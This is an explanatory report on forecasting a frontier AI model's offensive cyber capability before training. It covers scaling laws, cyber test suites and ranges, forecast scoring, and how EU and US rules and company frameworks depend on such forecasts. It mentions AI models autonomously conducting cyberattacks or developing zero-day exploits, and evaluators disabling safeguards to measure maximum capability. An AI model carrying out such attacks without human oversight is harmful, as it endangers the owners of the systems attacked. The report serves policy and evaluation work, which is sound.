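# Predicting a model's offensive cyber capability before training begins

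## What would have to be predicted, and from what information?

Offensive cyber capability is how well an AI model, working alone or helping a person, can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers and government institutes normally measure it by giving a finished model a set of security exercises and counting how many it solves. Some rules and proposals would apply before the developer has trained the model, so someone would have to estimate those results in advance. An estimate made before a model's main training run starts is a pre-training forecast. Such forecasts matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. At present these are large language models that can write software, run commands and work through long tasks.

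### How developers make a frontier model

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki describes modern AI as one fairly simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, plus a variety of methods for harnessing the resulting intelligence. Companies rarely document the whole sequence, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, does so for Beam, a model that anyone can download.

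Before training Beam, Reflection settled on a design with 501.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), of which 23.4 billion are active at any moment, and on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Those choices determine the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which for Beam gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The plan also covered the data mix, which was about 35% English web text, 35% code and 24% science and mathematics. Reflection tried to keep exploit collections and malware source code out of the training data.

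Small trial runs come next. Reflection's engineers trained a "ladder" of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, held the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, and recorded each model's loss, its average error in predicting unseen text. Through these points they fitted a scaling law of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and c the loss that would remain however much compute they spent. The constant a is positive and the exponent b negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The engineers tried every proposed change to the recipe on this ladder and treated gains or losses worth less than 5% of compute as noise.

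Small runs predict a large run poorly when they differ too much from it. Reflection learned little from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. Because the full run would go through its code about 2.3 times, the engineers reduced the small runs' data supply in proportion so that they repeated text at the same rate. Beam's final loss on held-out code and web text matched the prediction.

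Before training begins, when the forecast has to be ready, the developer has the training plan, the scaling ladder (a series of smaller models used to predict the larger one's performance), and the test results of earlier models. An outsider has whatever part of this information the developer shares.

Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, then took Reflection just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. When pretraining ends, the developer can measure the large model's loss instead of predicting it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A loss figure also does not show which abilities a model has. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure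 of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody foresaw which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. For Beam, Reflection first added an intermediate stage with material on programming contests, software engineering and the use of a command terminal. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model attempted tasks more than 100 million times, and training reinforced what had worked. This stage used 10,500 chips for four weeks, roughly 1.7 times the chip-weeks of pretraining. Scores were still rising with added compute, so the final score depended partly on when Reflection chose to stop, and a developer can change that choice long after a forecast is made. The effect can be large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Anthropic figures for three successive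 versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of general capability.

Testing overlaps with these last stages, so nobody learns the value being forecast until then. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says its members often run cyber evaluations at three points: before applying any safety measures, to find the maximum capability; after adding safeguards; and as close to release as possible, to catch late improvements.

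### What cyber tests measure

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard division of an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. These stages require several distinct skills. An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it to gain access or control that the owner never granted. The attacker then usually has to move from the first machine to others on the network, gaining higher privileges on the way. The attacker also has to chain these steps over a long operation, using the results of each step in the next. A model can be good at the early skills and poor at chaining, so a forecast of general "cyber capability" is too vague to check. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that existing evaluations concentrate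 on exploiting vulnerabilities and often leave out reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access once gained).

The easiest tests to run are question sets. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) combined public sets of questions on topics such as classes of vulnerability, secure coding and network forensics. These tests are easy to repeat and their scores are easy to compare across models, but they measure only knowledge, and strong models soon score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

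Besides the questions, Amazon used forty capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must obtain a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Reflection gave Beam fifty such challenges, built by the security-testing company Irregular. Beam worked alone in a sealed environment with up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and had to produce the exact flag to solve one. Irregular does not publish these challenges, which matters because a model may have been trained on the solutions to public ones.

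The overall score on such a suite depends heavily on its mix of difficulties. When Rodriguez and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on fifty unpublished challenges, it solved 11, or 22%. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Irregular's suite for Beam had 14 easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert challenge, so a score of 22% there would have indicated a different level of capability.

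Cyber ranges come closest to a real intrusion. They are simulated networks, sometimes laid out like a company's, in which a model has to explore, move between machines, raise its privileges and reach an objective, so they directly test whether it can chain steps together. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, ranges may lack human defenders, and their results depend on how testers set up the model as much as capture-the-flag results do.

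That set-up, called elicitation, consists of the tools, prompts, token budgets and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Reflection ran Beam in a general-purpose harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that a stronger harness could raise the score materially. Testers also differ over safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American government assessment in July 2026 in which evaluators disabled the safeguards around closed models to measure their maximum capability, although customers get the models with safeguards in place.

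### Four forecasts that are easy to confuse

A pre-training forecast is a probability distribution for the finished model's score at release, Y, given the planned compute C, the planned data mix D, the architecture A, and results R from smaller or earlier models. The forecaster fixes this distribution before the main run begins, for a named test and a stated level of elicitation. Y may be the share of challenges solved or a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as half the time. If the forecaster leaves the test or the elicitation open, two honest testers can later report different values of Y, and nobody can say whether the forecast was right.

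A forecast of the best model at some future date usually extends a trend in record scores, without considering any particular training run. These trends can change pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Writing for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found a sharper break in OpenAI's loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Even a trend that holds describes only the record-holder. A company's next model may fall well short of the record, so a rule that applies to that model needs its own estimate.

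Once training is under way, forecasters have much better evidence because they can examine the model itself. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used an internal precursor to forecast when induction heads would appear, giving an interval for each training run. Induction heads are small internal mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. The method raised no false alarms in 18 further runs where the ability was deliberately blocked. However, induction heads are far simpler than hacking. The method also needs a run in progress, so it could support a rule with checkpoints during training but cannot inform a decision on whether to start.

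Forecasts of real-world harm go further still, from a test score to damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine attack scenarios and split the risk in each into four factors. In simplified form:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Only expert judgement links a benchmark score to these factors. For one scenario, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate the factors at given scores, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about the quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about the chance of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Even a perfect forecast of the score would leave most of that disagreement unresolved.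 The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving access, shows that a model's test score can be a poor guide to the harm it causes. Language models write convincing phishing emails, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for the expected rise in attacks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry count dropped suddenly that spring, which the group behind it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing, though they allow that criminals may be slow to adopt new tools. Similarly, a high score on an intrusion test shows that a model can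 do a job under test conditions, but harm also depends on whether attackers want that job done, what it would take to do it without the model, and who is defending.

Of these forecasts, only the one for a single planned model is strictly a pre-training forecast. The others can serve as evidence for it. For example, a developer whose models usually score near the record can reasonably start from the trend in record scores.

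### How to score a forecast

Suppose that two forecasters, A and B, each predict what share of fifty capture-the-flag challenges a planned model will solve at release, with a stated harness and command budget. Each gives a median, which the result should exceed half the time, and an 80% interval, which should contain the result four times in five. A rule sets a threshold at 60%, so both also state the chance that the model will exceed it. The finished model solves 32 challenges, or 64%.

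| | Median | 80% interval | Error of the median | Interval score | Stated chance of passing 60% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 34–62% | 16 points | 48 | 14% | 0.74 |
| B | 44% | 14–74% | 20 points | 60 | 25% | 0.56 |

The error of the median is its distance from the result. Researchers often summarise the errors of many forecasts with the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If A's next two forecasts miss by 5 and 9 points, A's RMSE over the three is √((16² + 5² + 9²)/3), or about 11 points.

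For an 80% interval, the interval score is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside it. Lower scores are better. A's interval is 28 points wide and missed by 2, so A scores 48. B's interval contained the result but is 60 points wide, so B scores 60, which is worse. One miss is little evidence about whether A is overconfident. Judging that takes a series of forecasts, in which about eight of every ten 80% intervals should contain the result.

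The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. B does better than A on this score, even though A had the better median and interval score, because A gave only a 14% chance to the event that mattered for the rule. RMSE alone is therefore not enough for choosing a forecaster to predict whether a model will cross a threshold.

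Part of any forecasting error comes from the test's limited number of challenges. If the fifty challenges are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a model that can solve half the pool will typically score about 7 percentage points above or below 50% by chance. No forecasting method can remove that error, though a longer test would shrink it.

The timing of the forecast also matters. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a check that Anthropic made on its own trend. The company fitted a straight line to the capability index of eight earlier models, which rose 13.6 points a year, and found Claude Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the line, less than a month's worth of progress. The fit is close, but the index measures general ability, and Anthropic published the comparison after it had the result. The line also stopped at Claude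 Opus 4.6 and left out Mythos Preview, the model whose unusual jump was the subject of the post. A forecaster who had to commit beforehand could not have known which of the two models the line would fit.

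## Which rules act before training, and what do they need to know?

Few rules depend on a pre-training forecast of cyber capability. The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York cover models based on their training compute, which a developer can calculate from its plans. Most other schemes apply only once there is a finished model to test. Capability forecasts matter mainly in Europe, where developers may offer them as evidence, and in recent American proposals that would let officials limit training.

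### Europe's compute threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

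Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects providers to estimate a large run's total compute before training starts, because they allocate computing resources in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they should notify the Commission within two weeks, even though training is incomplete. If it is below, they should keep tracking their compute in case it passes the threshold.

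Providers may use any sound method of estimation. One option is to multiply parameters by tokens by six, as in the estimate for Beam above. Another starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose that a company plans to run 20,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% of peak. The formula gives about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30%, which would make no difference here.

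Near the threshold, the compute estimate depends heavily on post-training. The Commission counts all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as compute used to generate private synthetic data. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, and its reinforcement learning used about 1.7 times as many chip-weeks. If the chips ran at the same efficiency in both stages, the total was about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a true figure 30% higher would exceed the threshold. A developer who extends reinforcement learning late in a project could therefore push a model over the threshold even if the original plan put it well below.

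The compute calculation does not take hacking ability into account, but capabilities become relevant when a provider contests the classification by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The European Commission asks such providers for information about achieved or anticipated capabilities, and suggests including benchmark results forecast from scaling analyses. It also strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and likely tools. A pre-training forecast would draw on almost exactly the same information.

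A provider seeking an exemption bears the burden of proof. High-impact capabilities have no fixed level, so the provider has to show how its planned model will compare with the most advanced models, which keep changing. Planned safeguards do not count as a reason for exemption, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission grants an exemption and the facts behind it later change substantially, the provider must notify again and can lose the exemption.

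The duty to assess risk also begins early. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run and expects providers to assess systemic risk throughout it. The first assessment therefore has to rely on plans and earlier models. The guidelines are not binding and do not prescribe a numerical forecast of cyber capability.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the main obligations for general-purpose models remain generally unchanged. The two-week deadline was still in the Act's text as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations, including by fines, since 2 August 2026.

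The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a real forecast. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Signatories define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify it. The estimate covers timing rather than a particular model's score, but a company about to start its largest training run could hardly make it without considering what that run will produce. The Code also provides for lighter evaluations during training, at points set in advance, such as a given amount of compute. According to the legal text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate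 another adequate way of complying.

### American laws and the 10^26 threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a training compute threshold ten times Europe's. Companies developing certain powerful models, or intending to, had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and adversarial test results. The order's definition of these models mentioned the ability to enable powerful offensive cyber operations. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, however, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its cyber capability, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

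California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the means to shut a covered model down completely before they started training it. The bill's initial definition of a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), the bill would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency to oversee their development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

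California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold counts compute the developer intends to use, so a company can come under the law on the first day of a run. The law's main duties concern disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess dangerous capabilities and report on each new model when they release it.

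SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. One possible cause it lists is a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. A model that only helped a human hacker would not fit that clause, although testers usually count such help as part of offensive cyber capability.

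New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions and takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers removed an earlier ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois has enacted a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can meet such duties without predicting how well its next model will hack.

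### Tests on a finished model

Federal interest in measuring hacking ability grew quickly in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework to test the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The White House completed it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Testing is voluntary and takes place before a model's wider release. The framework measures offensive cyber capability directly, so it needs neither a compute threshold nor a forecast.

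By December, three serious bills were before Congress, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that federal practice has become stricter since the voluntary framework of August. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to evaluate models.

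Waiting for tests avoids the uncertainty of a forecast, but someone has to run the tests in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses another proposed federal scheme, in which private assessors would test models under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It argues that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier developers. Testing also happens after the model exists, when the developer's staff may be using it and a thief could steal it.

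It is harder to say whether emergency powers act before training, because they depend on what officials can foresee. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to harm on the scale named in SB 53. The definition covered a model's development as well as its use, so as written it could apply before release. Applying it to a planned model would require forecasting real-world harm, not just a test score.

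The procedure made that use unlikely. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (July 2026) describes emergency orders as based on imminent risk, which would be hard to show for an untrained model. A developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. An uncertain forecast would therefore weaken the American government's case, whereas under the European procedure it weakens the case of the company asking for an exemption.

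### Proposals that would reach training

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The outline that preceded the draft, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also included civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

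Under one provision that could affect a model before training, CAISI could require companies to set and respect limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. A limit on inputs such as compute would be fairly easy to check against a training plan, but a limit on capability growth would be much harder to apply. If CAISI allowed a company's next model to solve at most ten percentage points more of a cyber test suite than its last one, the company would want to know its chance of exceeding the limit before paying for the run. Without a good forecast, it would have to stop at intervals to test the partly trained model, or risk finishing one it could not use. CAISI would have to decide how large a risk to accept.

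Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. The emergency powers, however, would be available almost immediately.

Anthropic's proposals have changed in scope within weeks. In October 2026 the company was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in SB 53. A cyberattack was one of three permitted grounds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would have had 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

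In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control.

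Most of Amodei's plan can rely on tests. The waiting period, for example, would begin once a stronger model existed, so evaluators could measure how much stronger it was. But if officials wanted to block a training run before it started because of the danger of hacking, they would need some estimate of what the run would produce, unless they judged it on planned compute or on whether the developer had protected its systems well enough. They could also let training begin and stop it if a checkpoint test gave a worrying result.

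*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers create AIs above a specified capability level. A rule that applied this definition literally would have to take effect before a model reached that level, so it would require either a forecast or frequent tests during training.

### Company thresholds

Large developers have also published frameworks that tie safeguards to cyber capability. The Frontier Model Forum has compared its members' thresholds, most of which depend on whether a model could substantially help people with little expertise or carry out a complete attack by itself.

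OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It might do so by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical, the higher level, if it can develop working zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, for many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone.

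Anthropic's corresponding entry describes a model that can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" applies when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks that the additional expected harm is severe.

Some of these definitions are much easier for a forecaster to use than others. Meta's framework includes the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice. Testers could build such a network as a cyber range, and a forecaster could estimate the chance that a planned model will compromise it. Google DeepMind's level refers to expected harm, which a predicted test score cannot determine. Words such as "significantly" also leave room for disagreement, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge how much help is too much.

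The frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mainly call for tests on trained models, and none of their thresholds requires a cyber forecast before the main training run. Earlier versions did link testing to progress during development. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned evaluations whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic asked staff for informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would raise an existing model's test results before the next full assessment.

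OpenAI's framework of April 2025 gives the company a practical reason to forecast, even without a formal duty to do so. A model at the High capability level needs safeguards before release, but a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. If OpenAI discovered only at the end of training that a model had reached Critical, it would have gone through part of development without the required safeguards.

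The table lists when each rule applies, what it measures and what forecast it implies. A forecast of planned compute covers only an input and does not predict cyber capability.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Moment | Measure | Forecast implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice can fall before or during training; other duties continue through the model's life | More than 10^25 FLOP | Planned compute; benchmark scores if the provider contests the classification early |
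| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | During development and before release | Tiers of risk, including cyber offence | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| US order of 2023 | Revoked | Before and during training | More than 10^26 operations | Planned compute |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Before training and before release | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; risk of harm | Planned compute and cost |
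| California SB 53 | In force | Coverage from the start of training; model reports at release | More than 10^26 operations; revenue for the fuller duties | Planned compute |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Planned compute |
| US testing framework | Voluntary | Before release | Tests of hacking ability | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluation of models; emergency orders | Independent evaluations; catastrophic risk | None for evaluations; likely harm for an emergency order |
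| MONITOR Act | Bill | Before release | Independent evaluations | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Before internal use and release; possibly before training | Government tests; limits on inputs or capability growth | The next model's capability, if CAISI limits growth |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Before training, after training and between models | Risk assessments and outside tests | The planned model's capability, if officials block a run because of it |
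| OpenAI High and Critical | Company policy | Before release; for Critical, also during development | Cyber capability | None required, though Critical makes one useful |
| Anthropic cyber operations | Company policy | Tests on trained models | Cyber capability | None before training; informal forecasts between tests in the 2024 policy |
| Google DeepMind Cyber uplift level 1 | Company policy | Tests on trained models | Help with attacks and expected harm | None required |

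## Does planned compute predict loss, and does loss predict ability?

Most rules that take effect before training rely on planned compute. To forecast hacking ability from it, a forecaster has to predict the model's loss and then predict what a model with that loss can do. Developers predict loss well when they keep their training methods fixed. Predicting ability from loss is much less reliable, as figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show.

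### What loss measures

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If the model gave three successive correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the values are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.07. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. Loss is also called log-perplexity.

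OpenAI measures loss on its own source code. Staff quoted in online notes titled *GPT 4.5* consider this code their best test text because it is not public, so a model cannot have memorised it. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (e^−0.99), and GPT-4 about 40% (e^−0.91).

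### From compute to loss

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so doubling the model's size removes about 21% of the size term, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term.

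Compute enters through the rule of thumb used earlier for Beam:

C ≈ 6ND

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens. Loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so as compute C increases, the number of parameters N should grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the number of tokens D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both grow with the square root of compute, so a training run with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

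Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With the constants printed in their paper (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7), the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the compute, split evenly, the two shrinking terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls by only 4%, to about 1.86. Most of the predicted loss would therefore remain no matter how much compute was used.

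Those constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Part of the discrepancy arose because Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. They also averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, so their software stopped searching before it found the best constants. They have since confirmed that mistake.

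The table applies both versions to Chinchilla and to two larger budgets.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, printed constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The predictions of the printed and corrected formulas diverge as compute grows. At ten times Chinchilla's compute, they differ by about 0.06, slightly more than the whole improvement that the corrected formula predicts from the extra compute. At a hundred times, the printed constants predict a loss of 1.81. This is below the corrected value of E, so no amount of compute would achieve it if the corrected formula is right, although Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E.

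Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a far too narrow interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval was about fifty times wider. A regulator who received such a forecast could not have told from the interval alone that it was too narrow.

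The advice on how much data to train on held up better than the loss predictions. The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, based on two other methods. With the corrected constants, all three methods give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the analysis in various ways and confirmed that its guidance still held.

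OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the classic example of a successful loss prediction. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, its researchers fitted the simpler formula L(C) = aC^b + c, which Reflection later used for Beam, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. The researchers made the prediction shortly after the main run started, but they used no results from that run, so they could have made it beforehand. The loss prediction did not forecast GPT-4's ability at any particular task, which requires a separate forecast.

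### Why a new recipe needs a new curve

The constants in a scaling law describe one training recipe and one test text. Comparing Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9 with GPT-4's 0.91 doesn't show which model is better, because the two companies tested them on different text. Changing the architecture, data or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) can move the whole curve.

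Small differences in method can change what a scaling law recommends. Two years before Hoffmann and colleagues, a team led by Jared Kaplan fitted its own scaling law and concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on extra data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reviews later research into why the two teams disagreed. One group attributed the disagreement to how each team counted the compute of the model's last layer, how long the warm-up at the start of training lasted, and whether the team tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. Another found that much of the gap arose because Kaplan's team left some of the parameters out of its count.

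With newer architectures, even the formula's inputs are ambiguous. Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters at a time, less than 5%, and the formula doesn't specify which number to use for N. Reflection avoided the question by fitting loss directly to compute.

A better training recipe can also greatly reduce the loss for a given amount of compute. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its new recipe matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. Suppose that a company with such a recipe planned a run of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and that the recipe had the same effect as 50 times more compute. An outsider using the corrected Chinchilla formula would predict a loss of 1.97, but the company would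 get about 1.90. The recipe would remove half of the loss above E, and the outsider could not tell this from the planned compute.

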